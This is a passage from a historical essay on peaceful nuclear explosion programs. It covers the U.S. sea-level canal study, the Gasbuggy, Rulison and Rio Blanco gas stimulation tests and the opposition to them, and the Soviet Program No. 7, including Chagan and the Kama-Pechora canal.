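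This wiped out the advantage of nuclear explosives on Route 17, since the saving depended on the blast doing all the digging. In the Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, an engineer says that nuclear excavation could work only if it made a clean hole deep enough for the canal, and that the scientists knew nothing about this problem until the engineers arrived.

Livermore's physicists did not accept the verdict. In March 1970 Kelly told the commission that Soviet scientists had reported very stable slopes after explosions in clay shale, because the blast squeezed water out of the clay and hardened it. This is physically possible, but a canal's banks have to last for generations. Raymond Hill, the commissioner who had the most experience with water projects, replied that no nuclear crater was old enough to show how its slopes would erode.

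### Panama

The shale was also a diplomatic problem. In 1967 American and Panamanian negotiators drafted three treaties, including one that would have let the United States build a sea-level canal and given Panama a veto over nuclear methods. Someone leaked the drafts, the talks stopped, and neither country ratified them. But as long as nuclear explosives seemed to be the only affordable way to replace the aging canal, the United States could expect Panama to give way eventually. If Panama learned that the explosives would not work on Route 17, the United States would lose that leverage. Keiner found that the commission therefore avoided drawing attention to the shale, and Johnson left it out of his public statement on the commission's report for 1968.

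Panama's government wanted a canal but did not want it dug with nuclear explosives. Its ambassador said experiments had not shown that the radioactivity could be controlled. Panamanian and Colombian officials later suggested combining Routes 17 and 25 without using nuclear explosives. Colombians also resented the idea that the United States was studying their route mainly to frighten Panama into offering it better terms.

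The people who lived along Route 17 had less say than either government. In March 1966 delegates of the Guna and Chocó peoples traveled to Panama City to protest that the Americans had unloaded heavy equipment on their coasts without permission. By June the Guna leaders had agreed to the surveys, with the help of the Panamanian anthropologist Reina Torres de Araúz. The Army paid them for the trees it cut, including $7 for an avocado tree. This was better than what the AEC had done at Point Hope, but the agreement covered weather stations and trails, and nobody had asked the Guna to consent to the explosions.

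Marine biologists warned that any sea-level canal, however it was dug, would join two oceans that land had separated for about three million years, and that a venomous Pacific sea snake or a coral-eating starfish might spread into the Caribbean. The commissioners privately dismissed these critics as alarmists. In April 1970 the biologist Ernst Mayr, who chaired a National Academy of Sciences committee on the canal, told the *Washington Post* that he personally opposed nuclear excavation. By then the commissioners had turned against it on engineering grounds.

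### What the commission found in 1970

Pell writes that the commission's final report judged nuclear excavation not technologically feasible, while Coulombe writes that it called the feasibility unproven. The commission's own words support Coulombe. In their cover letter, the commissioners advised against making any decision on canal policy "in the expectation that nuclear excavation technology will be available". But they remained confident, according to *The Nuclear Sea-Level Canal Engineering Feasibility Field Studies*, that nuclear explosives would "someday" move earth on many large projects.

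The stronger version may come from the commissioners' private remarks about Panama. In July 1970 Hill told the others that Route 17 was "an impossible situation" and that their work had proved the opposite of what they had expected. The commission had fairly good evidence against craters in clay shale, but hardly any evidence about the volcanic rock of Route 25, because the necessary tests had not taken place. Nixon (1969), in *Message to the Congress Transmitting Annual Report*, had acknowledged that the planned cratering tests would not finish in time for the commission to evaluate them fully.

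The last chance for a nuclear-dug canal was Sturtevant, a planned test explosion of 170 kilotons. Kenneth Fields, a canal commissioner who had worked for the AEC, argued in October 1969 that without the test the United States would be negotiating with Panama at Panama's "mercy". He did not persuade his colleagues, and in the spring of 1970 the Nixon administration let the season of suitable weather pass without conducting it. On December 1 the canal commission recommended a conventionally dug canal on Route 10, at a cost of $2.88 billion.

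### Which obstacle decided it

The treaty clause did the most to stop the nuclear plan. It delayed the Cabriolet test for almost two years, and concern about violating it counted against the Sturtevant test. Groves blamed the lag in testing for every unresolved technical question. A lack of money and the war in Vietnam also slowed the work, but even with more money and successful tests, the United States would have needed the Soviet Union and dozens of other governments to agree to a treaty amendment before it could dig.

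Coulombe's argument that unstable slopes mattered as much as public relations is convincing for Panama, where the shale made the nuclear route more expensive than the conventional ones regardless of the treaty. It is less convincing for the project as a whole, because the shale did not affect the estimate for Route 25, which was still the cheapest route in 1970. According to Coulombe, the commission thought the political obstacles could probably be overcome if the technology worked. Seaborg, who had more reason than anyone to be optimistic about the treaty, was less hopeful.

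A cleaner explosive would have shrunk the area to evacuate and made it easier for a President to approve tests, especially under the AEC's looser reading. But it could not have eliminated the debris, which the stricter reading required. It also would not have stabilized the shale, reduced the ground shock or given Panama a reason to accept American explosives on its land.

Smaller charges would have reduced both the fallout and the shock, but they would have eliminated the savings, which came only at yields that hardly anyone would want nearby. Groves calculated that at 20 to 50 kilotons nuclear digging was barely competitive with ordinary methods, before counting environmental harm. He could think of few future projects besides the canal that could use larger charges.

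A new canal also turned out to be less urgent than Bundy had supposed. Tankers too large for the Panama Canal were already sailing around the Cape of Good Hope rather than through Suez. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory notes that the commission did not expect traffic to exceed the existing canal's capacity until 1995. That forecast effectively shelved the scheme, and the United States never built the conventional canal either.

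## Nuclear explosions in American gas fields, 1967 to 1977

Plowshare's gas projects avoided the treaty problem that had blocked the canal. Freeing natural gas takes no crater, so engineers could set off the explosion more than a kilometer underground, where they expected the debris to stay. Unlike the Alaskan harbor, the gas projects also attracted companies willing to invest their own money. Between 1967 and 1973 the AEC and its industrial partners carried out three tests, one in New Mexico and two in Colorado. All three produced gas, but nobody ever sold any of it.

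### Cavity, chimney and cracks

Natural gas fills tiny pores in rock, and how fast it reaches a well depends on the rock's permeability, or how easily gas can flow through it. In permeable rock, a hole a few inches wide can drain a large area. In the "tight" sandstones under parts of the Rocky Mountains, gas flows so slowly that an ordinary well may never repay the cost of drilling it. Engineers can shorten the distance gas has to seep through the rock by widening the hole or cracking the rock around it, and a nuclear explosion does both.

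A contained explosion opens a cavity that soon collapses into a chimney of rubble surrounded by cracked rock. In a 1974 report, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, explained that gas seeps through the cracks into the chimney, which acts as a well several hundred feet wide. A crew then drills back in to collect the gas. The chimney's size depends on depth as well as yield, because the cavity stops growing once the pressure inside equals the weight of the rock above.

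The scientists predicted the chimney more accurately than the cracks. At Gasbuggy, the first test, they forecast a chimney 334 feet high and later estimated it at 333, but the cracks extended about 340 feet from the center instead of the predicted 393. The cracks mattered more commercially because most of the gas had to travel through them. An official at the Bureau of Mines told GAO that the cracks at Gasbuggy and at the next test, Rulison, might already be closing. AEC officials concluded from the same data that they were still open. More tests could have narrowed the disagreement, but they would have been very expensive.

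### Gasbuggy, Rulison and Rio Blanco

The costs, shares and forecasts in the table come from the GAO. The table gives gas volumes in cubic feet because Americans price gas by the thousand cubic feet (about 28 cubic meters).

| | Gasbuggy | Rulison | Rio Blanco |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 10, 1967 | September 10, 1969 | May 17, 1973 |
| Yield (kilotons) | 29 | 40 | Three of 33 |
| Depth (m) | 1,292 | 2,568 | 1,780, 1,899 and 2,039 |
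| Cost | $5.7 million | About $8 million | About $8.4 million |
| Companies' share | 40% | 80% | 85% |
| Forecast before the shot (cubic feet) | 3.7 billion | 1.7 to 7.1 billion | 20 to 25 billion |
| Estimate after testing (cubic feet) | 0.9 billion | 2 to 6 billion | Still pending in 1974 |
| Gas from the test wells (cubic feet) | About 450 million by 1972 | 455 million | 125 million |
| Radioactivity that caused concern | Tritium, krypton-85, carbon-14 | Tritium, krypton-85, carbon-14 | Cesium-137, strontium-90 |

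Gasbuggy was a joint project with the El Paso Natural Gas Company. The AEC estimated that the well would yield more than five times as much gas as ordinary wells nearby. This was only a quarter of what the partners had forecast, because the geology differed from their assumptions. Pell writes that all the radioactivity stayed underground, but AEC and Livermore officials told GAO that a little had seeped up through a firing cable.

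Rulison, a joint project with the Austral Oil Company, used a larger explosive than Gasbuggy but made a smaller chimney. The explosion was about twice as deep, and the greater weight of rock limited its effects. The blast reached less than a quarter of the thickness of the gas-bearing rock. AEC officials said they had believed even before Gasbuggy that a single explosive per well would not be profitable.

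Gas engineers could not solve this kind of problem with bigger explosives, as canal engineers had planned to, because people lived nearby and the ground shock limited them to about 100 kilotons at a time. So at Rio Blanco they stacked three smaller explosives in one hole and fired them together, expecting the chimneys to merge into a single column about 1,400 feet high.

Testing showed that the chimneys were unconnected and that the cracks did not extend as far as predicted, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Rio Blanco, Colorado, Site*. Nordyke, the former Livermore official, nevertheless writes that all three tests went off without incident and greatly increased gas production. Pell also reports that the cavities stayed separate, but adds that no gas could be found in the top one. This seems to be a mistake, because the first well, drilled into the top chimney, produced 97.7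 million cubic feet in 28 days. The missing gas was the gas that should have flowed into the top chimney from the two lower ones. A second well, drilled into the lowest chimney a year later, produced 27 million cubic feet in a week.

Nordyke's description is fair for the first two tests, which were meant to show that an explosion could increase the flow. It is too favorable for Rio Blanco, which was meant to show that a stack of explosives could work as a single explosive. The top chimney gave about 3.5 million cubic feet a day, roughly the average rate that the 20-year forecast required. But gas wells flow fastest at the start, and the pressure in this one fell so quickly that the partners stopped the first test after six days.

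### Who paid

The AEC wanted industry to pay for most of the fieldwork. Pell reports that under the Rulison contract, private companies were to cover 90 percent of an expected $6.5 million. That share seems specific to this contract, and by GAO's count the companies paid less than 90 percent in all three tests. GAO's totals leave out the nuclear material and federal employees' salaries, so the federal share was larger than those totals show.

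The arrangement still affected how projects ended. The AEC had kept Chariot going for three years after learning that the harbor had no customer, because it was spending its own budget. A company that had to pay most of the bill could leave, and several did. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, Continental Oil dropped a proposed gas test called Dragon Trail in 1969 because it would have had to drill deeper than planned. About 20 oil companies negotiated a contract to break up oil shale with a nuclear explosion and then rejected it.

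### Why nobody sold the gas

Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, was the main difficulty. Some of it replaces the ordinary hydrogen in methane, the main component of natural gas, so filters cannot remove it. Burning the gas releases the tritium in water vapor. Livermore designed an explosive for gas wells that kept the amount of tritium below 0.2 grams. Operators could also mix the gas with ordinary gas, or wait, since about 99 percent of the radioactivity came out in a well's first year.

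A Livermore study found that the diluted gas, even from a well's first year, would give customers less than 1 percent of the radiation they already received from natural sources. Crews at Rulison burned the gas at the well, and the U.S. Department of Energy later put the measured dose from this flaring at 1/50,000 of the annual limit for the public.

Under AEC rules, anyone who used radioactive gas needed a license, so selling the gas would have required the agency to exempt every household on the pipeline. A company had to request the exemption and submit an environmental report, and GAO found that none had asked by 1974. One gas company told GAO that it would not apply until commercial development looked imminent, and that Rio Blanco had been disappointing. Pell writes instead that the AEC would not permit Austral to sell the Rulison gas, but GAO's account is more reliable because its auditors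 interviewed the officials involved at the time.

The right to sell Rulison's gas was worth fighting for only as a precedent for selling gas from many other wells. At about $0.23 per thousand cubic feet, the price of newly developed Rocky Mountain gas, all the gas that the one well produced was worth roughly $105,000, less than the $155,676 it had cost to settle neighbors' claims for damage from the blast.

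That would have required the public to accept the gas, and the comparison with natural radiation was less persuasive than it looked, because customers would be choosing between gas with a little tritium and gas with none, at about the same price. The AEC also could not say that the extra dose was harmless. It had acknowledged in a report on reactor safety that there was too little data to show that very low doses had no effect. If harm is proportional to dose, adding 1 percent to the natural background dose of ten million customers does as much total harm as doubling that dose for 100,000 people. Nordyke, who thought the risk trivial, concluded that getting Americans to accept any product containing radioactivity was "difficult if not impossible".

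Rio Blanco then produced gas containing radioactive materials that the planners had not expected. The discovery of cesium-137 stopped the flaring. Pell reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the AEC's regulatory work in 1975, refused to let anyone sell the gas because it contained strontium-90.

### The arithmetic of scale

Nordyke gives an economic reason for the end of the program. Nuclear stimulation would be profitable only if companies used it at hundreds of wells over several decades, which they found daunting as the public grew more worried about the environment. A large program would lower the cost of each well, but it would also mean more sources of radioactivity and more communities that could object.

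A single well could not earn back its cost. At $0.23 per thousand cubic feet, Gasbuggy's estimated lifetime output was worth about $207,000, but the project cost $5.7 million. Rulison cost $8 million, and its gas was worth between $460,000 and $1.4 million. Rio Blanco cost $8.4 million, and its gas would have been worth at most $5.8 million even if it had produced everything the AEC forecast.

Routine wells would have been cheaper than experiments. A task force sponsored by the Federal Power Commission, which regulated gas prices, assumed that a 100-kiloton explosive would cost $450,000 and that explosives would make up about half of the investment. A well with five of them would cost about $4.5 million and would have to produce about 20 billion cubic feet to recover that at the 1970s price, before interest. Prices were likely to rise, since the Federal Power Commission expected demand to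 exceed supply by 13.7 trillion cubic feet in 1985, but a well like Rulison would have needed a much higher price to recover its cost.

Companies also had to recover the development costs. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, the gas tests had cost about $82 million by 1974, and even 25 years of production from the three wells would recover only 15 to 40 percent of that. The total appears to combine government and private spending, since GAO reported $33.7 million from the AEC and about $46 million from private firms through mid-1973. Aspen Journalism, a Colorado news organization, attributes the whole sum to the government.

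The table spreads that $82 million over programs of different sizes. It assumes five explosives per well, except in the last row, which uses the task force's estimate of what it would take to recover 40 to 50 percent of the region's tight gas. The damage claims are calculated at 166 per well, the number from Rio Blanco by December 1973. The last column assumes a 1 in 10,000 chance that any one explosion leaks badly, a number invented for illustration.

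| Wells | Explosives | Development cost per well | Damage claims | Chance of at least one bad leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $82 million | 166 | 0.05% |
| 20 | 100 | $4.1 million | 3,320 | 1% |
| 500 | 2,500 | $164,000 | 83,000 | 22% |
| 5,680 | 29,680 | $14,000 | 943,000 | 95% |

Spread over 20 wells, development costs nearly double the price of each well. Spread over 500, they add little, but 500 wells would require 2,500 explosions, all of which would have to be justified to people living nearby. A pipeline is another reason to drill many wells. The Environmental Law Reporter's *Project Rio Blanco Goes Ahead Despite Environmental Challenges* (1973) gives the AEC's estimate that it would take 20 to 60 producing wells, and between 60 and 300 explosions, to justify building a major one.

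The actual figures could have been better or worse. Livermore officials thought repeated explosions in one area would do less and less damage to plaster, but they had not determined what the shaking would do to foundations. About 20 percent of the 245 announced weapons tests in Nevada over ten years had released detectable radioactivity, though most of the leaks were small and those tests were much shallower for their size than the explosions in the gas fields. Still, in 1972 the AEC's scientific advisers wrote that the risks would be "certainly larger" for 30,000 explosions than for the few hundred underground tests so far.

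The task force's pace would have meant one to two and a half nuclear explosions a day for 35 to 65 years. Before Rio Blanco, the AEC evacuated everyone within about 7.5 miles and asked people up to 14.5 miles away to stay out of buildings. It also had workers leave eight mines, some more than 50 miles away. Officials planned much the same routine for commercial fields, perhaps four times a year, with explosions 5 to 30 minutes apart. They expected each session to last no more than eight hours and pointed out that past evacuees had accepted payment for the inconvenience, though those people had been asked to put up with it only once, for an experiment.

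Each well would also have produced 1,000 to 3,000 barrels of water a day for about a year, with 20 to 150 times the radioactivity allowed by the international standard for drinking water. The task force proposed piping the water up to 200 miles to a disposal site, which would have accounted for most of the $0.10 per thousand cubic feet it budgeted for surface equipment. Livermore officials thought this too expensive. They also disliked evaporating the water, because that would release its tritium into the air. They had not chosen another method by 1974.

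Even the economic half of the plan depended on wells that nobody had built. Recovering 240 trillion cubic feet of gas from 5,680 wells would have required about 42 billion from each, at least seven times the best estimate for Rulison. The AEC hoped to get that much by firing 100-kiloton explosives one after another in the same hole, from the bottom up. It planned to try this with five explosives in Wyoming, in a project called Wagon Wheel. According to *The Wagon Wheel Project*, a history of the plan, the AEC published a draft environmental statement in January 1972. Two years later it still had not decided whether to request funding for the project.

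Communities had some say over these explosions, though at first only as a courtesy. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, promised Colorado's governor in 1970 that Rio Blanco would not go ahead unless state officials agreed. His successor, James Schlesinger, repeated the promise in January 1973, calling it "not a question of legal right but an example of intergovernment comity". The AEC could easily keep that promise for one test, but in a program covering three states and lasting for decades, it would have given every new governor a chance to stop the work. Bills introduced in 1968, 1969 and 1972 to let the AEC sell nuclear explosions to companies did not require the states' agreement, and Congress passed none of them.

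### The cheaper rival

Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, also cracks the rock around a well, but with liquid pumped in at high pressure. Sand in the liquid holds the cracks open. Companies had used it for years, but without success in the deep, tight rock of the Rocky Mountains, where water could make clay in the rock swell and block the gas. They thought they could solve this with much larger treatments and a different fluid.

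The task force estimated costs for 1980, assuming that investors wanted a 15 percent return. In Wyoming's Green River Basin, nuclear gas would cost $0.66 per thousand cubic feet at the well, plus $0.10 for cooling and cleaning, while hydraulic fracturing would cost $0.63. GAO then varied the assumptions. If the cracks stayed open, the explosives were cheap and the gas needed no extra equipment, nuclear gas would cost $0.51, less than gas from hydraulic fracturing. If the cracks closed within ten years, the explosives were expensive and the gas needed the equipment, it would cost $1.10. Hydraulic fracturing would cost $0.89 in its worst case. Nuclear gas could therefore have been cheaper, but it was the riskier investment even leaving radioactivity aside.

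The government had hardly examined the alternative, large-scale hydraulic fracturing. It spent $33.7 million on nuclear stimulation before spending anything on large-scale fracturing, for which the 1974 budgets provided about $1.2 million. When GAO's draft listed more problems with the nuclear method, the AEC's chairman replied that nobody had studied fracturing closely enough to find its problems. That was fair, but it also reflected badly on the AEC's own priorities. Critics had complained before Rio Blanco that fracturing was being neglected, and one expert told a Senate subcommittee that he would give ten-to-one odds on conventional techniques.

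The AEC answered that companies would not be paying 85 percent of the cost of Rio Blanco if an easier method were available. The Environmental Law Reporter found some merit in this, but noted that federal money had paid for much of the earlier research, which made the nuclear option look cheaper to the companies than it was. The critics eventually turned out to be right. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Rulison, Colorado, Site*, companies have drilled extensively around the old test site in recent years, helped by improved hydraulic fracturing. Regulators now monitor those wells in case new cracks reach the radioactivity left by the explosion.

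The nuclear method also threatened the region's oil shale, a rock from which companies hoped to extract oil. An Interior Department official thought that about 300 billion barrels might be recoverable, with about six times the energy of the gas. The department concluded that nuclear explosions could collapse the mines, and that nobody should use them beneath the shale before or during mining. The AEC disagreed, but the Interior Department managed most of the land.

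### How opponents got a veto

In the 1960s, people who objected to a Plowshare project could stop it only if its sponsors needed something from them, as they did in Pennsylvania. Columbia Gas wanted to set off a 24-kiloton explosive about a kilometer under Sproul State Forest and store gas in the chimney it created. The AEC called the place a "hole in the map", although it was about 48 kilometers from Pennsylvania State University. The company promised that the project, called Ketch, would help the local economy, and in April 1968 a local newspaper printed the headline "If Successful, 'Ketch' will Employ 2 to 4 Men".

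The county's labor union council gave the commissioners a petition with 4,600 signatures. At a public forum that April, the audience questioned the project's supporters for more than three and a half hours. Within three months Columbia Gas withdrew its application to lease the site. The company withdrew to look for other sites, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's history, but never carried out the project anywhere. The petition had no legal force, but it worked because the company needed a lease on public land and state officials were accountable to the people who signed it.

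Opponents of Rulison had no similar way to block the test, because the site was on private land, Austral held the lease, and the company needed no approval from the state. They went to court instead. The legal challenges helped delay the explosion from May until September 1969 but did not stop it, even after a Denver lawyer, Tom Lamm, took the case to Supreme Court Justice Thurgood Marshall. On the day of the test, about 50 protesters from Aspen watched from the press tent several miles away, some with posters reading "No contamination without representation".

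Groups then sued to prevent the flaring. In March 1970 Judge Alfred Arraj ruled that the flaring did not threaten public health and that the AEC was taking proper care. But he accepted that the plaintiffs had standing, meaning the right to bring the case. Zachary Thompson, a historian cited by Aspen Journalism, considers the decision on standing the important result, because an appeals court had earlier held that citizens could not sue the government over nuclear tests.

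In January 1970 President Nixon signed the National Environmental Policy Act, which required federal agencies to publish a statement of the environmental effects of any major project and invite comment. The AEC had chosen to commission the Cape Thompson studies in Alaska, but it was legally required to write the Rio Blanco statement. The law made the AEC publish its plans and alternatives, which critics could use, though it gave no one the power to veto a project. Opponents asked why the agency was not trying hydraulic fracturing instead.

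Critics could have sued over the statement but decided not to. The Environmental Law Reporter gives several reasons, including the cost of expert witnesses and the AEC's insistence that it had not committed itself to anything beyond this test. The most interesting is that many critics were so sure Rio Blanco would fail that they preferred to let it happen. They thought a failed test would do more to prevent hundreds of later explosions than a lawsuit that might only postpone this one. The test did fail, though letting it go ahead meant accepting some property damage and the risk that they were wrong.

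Other groups did sue, in state court, over the permit that Colorado law required for putting radioactive material into the state's underground water. Three days before the explosion, the judge upheld the permit but ruled that any Colorado citizen could challenge it and that the state could regulate this part of an AEC project. He based the state's authority on an agreement with the AEC that the agency could change on its own, so the AEC could take that authority away.

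They therefore went to the voters, collecting nearly 70,000 signatures, well above the 50,000 required. On November 5, 1974, Coloradans approved an amendment to the state constitution by 399,818 votes to 291,284, according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 10, Prohibit Nuclear Device Detonation Initiative (1974)*. The amendment bars anyone from placing a nuclear explosive in the ground in Colorado until the state's voters have approved that particular detonation. State officials must also certify that enough non-state money is available to compensate everyone who might foreseeably be harmed. Under the Colorado Constitution's *Nuclear Detonations* (1974), responsibility for damage applies "without regard to negligence", so a company could not avoid it by showing that it had been careful.

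The amendment made the problem of scale much worse. A company could win one statewide vote for one unusual test, but developing a gas field required permission for hundreds of explosions. The company would also have to set aside money beforehand for the harm they might do, whereas the AEC had previously dealt with claims afterward. It was doubtful that a state could impose such conditions on a federal project, and the AEC's lawyers had argued in 1969 that commercial explosions would be immune to state regulation, but the question has never been tested.

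The 58 percent majority shows that opposition extended well beyond activists in Aspen, but it may overstate how strongly voters felt about nuclear gas. Chapman notes in *Citizen Initiative Process Allows Coloradans to Go Nuclear, or Not* that voters approved all ten constitutional measures on that day's ballot. They also elected Richard Lamm governor. As a state legislator, Lamm had fought Rulison in court and, according to The Colorado Sun, lost each time.

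### Closure

The vote came too late to explain why the tests stopped. By then, Rio Blanco's disappointing results were a year old and the AEC had no money set aside for another explosion, although its chairman had still told GAO in March 1974 that nuclear stimulation "holds promise". The last production test at Rio Blanco ended that December. A month later the AEC ceased to exist, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over Plowshare.

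Sources disagree about when the program ended. The U.S. Department of Energy gives June 30, 1975, the end of that budget year, while Nordyke and Pell give 1977. Funding for a separate program probably ended in 1975, and the remaining work in 1977. According to the department, the program ended because nobody could prove that the country's energy needs justified "the elaborate procedures that would be required". At the time, after the Arab oil embargo of 1973, the government was looking for fuel almost anywhere.

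Pell quotes a representative of the new agency who spoke more frankly at a 1976 conference on oil and gas. The representative said that fracturing wells with nuclear explosives was "not commercially attractive" at its present stage, and that public acceptance was just as important: "it has never been favorable and is downright hostile at this time". The representative saw no prospect of improvement soon, and cited the "voluminous environmental statements" as an example of the problem.

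## The Soviet program, 1965 to 1988

American opponents of nuclear gas had petitions, lawsuits and finally a statewide vote, but Soviet citizens had none of these. Their government told them almost nothing about its peaceful nuclear explosions, and people living near a chosen site could not refuse one. Nordyke counts 122 explosions at 115 sites between 1965 and 1988. Soviet engineers used them to try nearly everything that Plowshare's planners had proposed, and industry used some of the results for years. But the engineers never dug the canal they most wanted, they dropped several other uses after one or two attempts, and the program ended about three years before the Soviet Union dissolved.

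### Ministries as customers

The Soviet program was officially called "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy", or Program No. 7. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which made the country's nuclear weapons, ran it. Alexander Zakharenkov, a chief designer at the Chelyabinsk-70 weapons laboratory in the Urals, headed the program. The older weapons laboratory, Arzamas-16, began by adapting military explosives, but Chelyabinsk-70 soon became the main supplier. It provided the devices for 60 of the 80 explosions on what is now Russian territory, according to *Интегральная база данных о мирных ядерных взрывах на территории бывшего СССР* (Васильев, Горин and colleagues, 2018), a paper by Russian nuclear specialists about a database of the explosions.

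The ministry's customers were other ministries, so it did not need to win over private companies as the AEC did. The Ministry of Geology ordered 39 explosions to study the earth's crust, and the gas industry ordered 25 to make storage cavities. The oil, gas and geology ministries together sponsored 21 to bring up more oil and gas. The coal, fertilizer and oil refining industries ordered one or two each. Within five years about ten ministries were taking part. They did not have to promise investors a 15 percent return on a gas field, and households could not switch to a supplier whose gas contained no tritium.

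Starting in 1969, Soviet scientists described some of this work to Plowshare's scientists in a series of private meetings, and to other foreigners at the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Soviet newspapers of the early 1970s explained only its general purpose and left out places and results, so American physicists probably knew more about some of the explosions than the people who lived near them. In September 1979, engineers set off a 0.3-kiloton device in a working coal mine in eastern Ukraine at five in the morning without telling local residents. After the Soviet Union broke up, regional politicians were still trying to find out what had happened. JPRS's *Science & Technology Central Eurasia* (1992), an American government digest of translated news, lists a Moscow television item from August 1992 in which the leader of Kemerovo, in Siberia, wanted someone to check a claim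 about nuclear tests in 1984.

### Lakes and dams

Efim Slavsky, the weapons minister, ordered the first explosion himself. On January 15, 1965, engineers fired a 140-kiloton device 178 meters under the dry bed of the Chagan River, on the edge of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan. They wanted the crater and its raised lip, which would dam the river, to store spring floodwater for cattle and crops in the dry months. The blast made a hole 408 meters wide and 100 meters deep, about the size of the American Sedan crater. That spring the crater took in 6.4 million cubic meters of water, and another 10 million collected behind the lip. Nordyke heard from a former Soviet diplomat that Slavsky was the first person to swim in the lake.

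Chagan succeeded as a construction project. *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions*, a summary by the industry's World Nuclear Association, counts a dam in Kazakhstan, evidently the one at Chagan, as the only significant construction that either country's program produced.

The explosive got 5 to 7 kilotons of its yield from fission, and about 20 percent of its radioactive products escaped, so the blast released roughly as much fission debris as a fission bomb of 1 to 1.4 kilotons. Several days later the lip of the crater was giving off 20 to 30 roentgens an hour, enough to expose a person to 100 roentgens, about the threshold for radiation sickness, in three to five hours. Crews with earthmoving machines cut a channel through this lip shortly after the explosion, and Nordyke does not report what doses they received. At the next crater, Sary-Uzen, in October 1965, the engineers cut the channel with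 a line of ordinary explosives, which they buried beforehand and set off a few minutes after the nuclear blast, so nobody had to go in.

American and Japanese instruments detected debris from Chagan over Japan. The explosion appeared to breach the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which forbids explosions that spread debris across a border. The United States took it for a weapons test that had leaked and asked for an explanation. The Soviet government answered that the explosion had been deep underground, and that so little had escaped that fallout abroad "should be excluded". After a few more exchanges, the Americans stopped pursuing the matter.

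Soviet planners said dry regions needed more than 50 such reservoirs, each requiring 20 to 50 kilotons. They built none after 1965. Sary-Uzen, a 1.1-kiloton shot, was cleaner, but groundwater flooded the crater within three months and its sides slid in, reducing its depth from 31 meters to 20.

In 1969 and 1970 the program fired three larger explosions, of 31, 84 and 75 kilotons, on the Mangyshlak Plateau east of the Caspian Sea. The stated aim was to make reservoirs by letting the ground sink into a deep cavity, a method that releases almost no radioactivity. Two of the three left shallow craters, and nobody is known to have stored water in them. Russian newspapers later reported that the military had been looking for a place to test megaton weapons. The reports are unconfirmed, but Nordyke finds them consistent with the military's opening of a new site for large tests on the Arctic island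 of Novaya Zemlya in 1972. If they are true, the Soviet government used peaceful explosions as a cover for weapons testing, as its delegate Emelyanov had accused Plowshare of doing in 1958.

### The Kama-Pechora canal

The Caspian Sea had been falling for about 35 years, partly because of the climate and partly because towns and farms took water from the rivers that feed it. Water agencies proposed to refill it by diverting part of the Pechora, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Kama, which reaches the Caspian through the Volga. This required a 112-kilometer canal. Program No. 7 proposed blasting the central 65 kilometers, where the ground is highest, with several hundred nuclear explosives, firing up to 20 at once with a combined yield of up to 3 megatons. Early estimates put the cost at a third to a half that of ordinary digging. Nordyke thinks rivalry with the American plans for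 Panama may have driven the proposal. In the fall of 1969 Gosplan, the state planning agency, approved the canal.

The engineers had already tested a row of charges in November 1968, when they fired three 0.24-kiloton explosives together at Semipalatinsk and made a trench 142 meters long. The trench was 20 to 30 percent narrower and about 25 percent shallower than they had expected based on a single shot, but its dimensions agreed with those from the American Buggy test once Nordyke allowed for the different rock.

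The ground along the route was a bigger problem. The northern 30 kilometers of the nuclear section ran through sandstone and similar rock, much like the rock at the test site. The southern 35 kilometers were mostly waterlogged river deposits, and the Ministry of Reclamation and Water Resources doubted that banks made of them would stand. It sponsored a test called Taiga on the route, in the Perm region west of the Urals. On February 23, 1971, three 15-kiloton explosives went off together about 127 meters down, a little deeper than the depth given by the cratering formula.

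The blast opened a trench about 700 meters long and 340 meters wide, almost 50 percent larger than expected. But the wet sides slid in and left it only 10 to 15 meters deep. The banks settled at 8 to 10 degrees, close to the best that Groves, the American canal engineer, had hoped for from nuclear charges in Panama's wet shale. The Soviet reports of stable slopes that the AEC's John Kelly had cited a year earlier concerned clay shale. The river deposits did not hold such slopes, and they made up more than half of the section that the nuclear engineers had offered to dig. Crews could have dredged the trench deeper, but, as in Panama, that would have reduced the saving.

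Taiga also showed that a cleaner explosive did little to help with the treaty. Each device got only about 0.3 kilotons from fission, so the three together produced less than 1 kiloton of fission debris, compared with 5 to 7 for Chagan. Several countries still detected the radioactivity, and governments including those of the United States and Sweden protested.

Soviet scientists knew they could not build the canal this way without foreign consent. The treaty's Russian text was looser, but probably not loose enough to allow several hundred cratering explosions. They wanted the meetings with Plowshare's scientists partly to agree on radiation limits that would replace the test of whether instruments could detect debris abroad. The two sides met four times between 1969 and 1975 without settling the question. Nobody punished the Soviet Union for Chagan or Taiga, so the treaty did little to stop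 single tests. It was a much greater obstacle to the canal, because the government could hardly have explained away years of megaton blasts as isolated leaks.

The canal's last obstacle was opposition from Soviet academics and officials, who began to object that the government's plans for diverting rivers would move so much Arctic water south that they might change the climate and the flow of rivers. These objections did not concern radiation and applied equally to a canal dug with excavators. The government was used to consulting these critics, and by the mid-1980s it had largely given up the diversions.

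Nordyke is inconsistent about when environmental concerns cost the canal its government support. In his summary, he says this happened in the early 1970s, but in his detailed account he dates the opposition to the late 1970s and early 1980s. He also describes Soviet scientists restating their plans in January 1975, and Soviet diplomats citing the canal that year and the next when they asked for a high limit on group explosions. The later dates are more convincing because they rest on particular events. Nuclear digging ended sooner, in December 1974, with a small explosion meant to start a landslide that would form a dam. Geology and the treaty had stopped these explosions years before objections to moving rivers ended the canal.

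### Runaway gas wells

The most dramatic Soviet use began on December 1, 1963, when drillers in the Urtabulak gas field in Uzbekistan lost control of a well. It burned for almost three years and lost more than 12 million cubic meters of gas a day, which Nordyke compares to the needs of a city the size of St. Petersburg. Crews could not cap it at the surface because the lower part of its steel lining had no cement around it. Their attempts forced gas into neighboring wells, and the gas contained enough poisonous hydrogen sulfide to endanger the crews.

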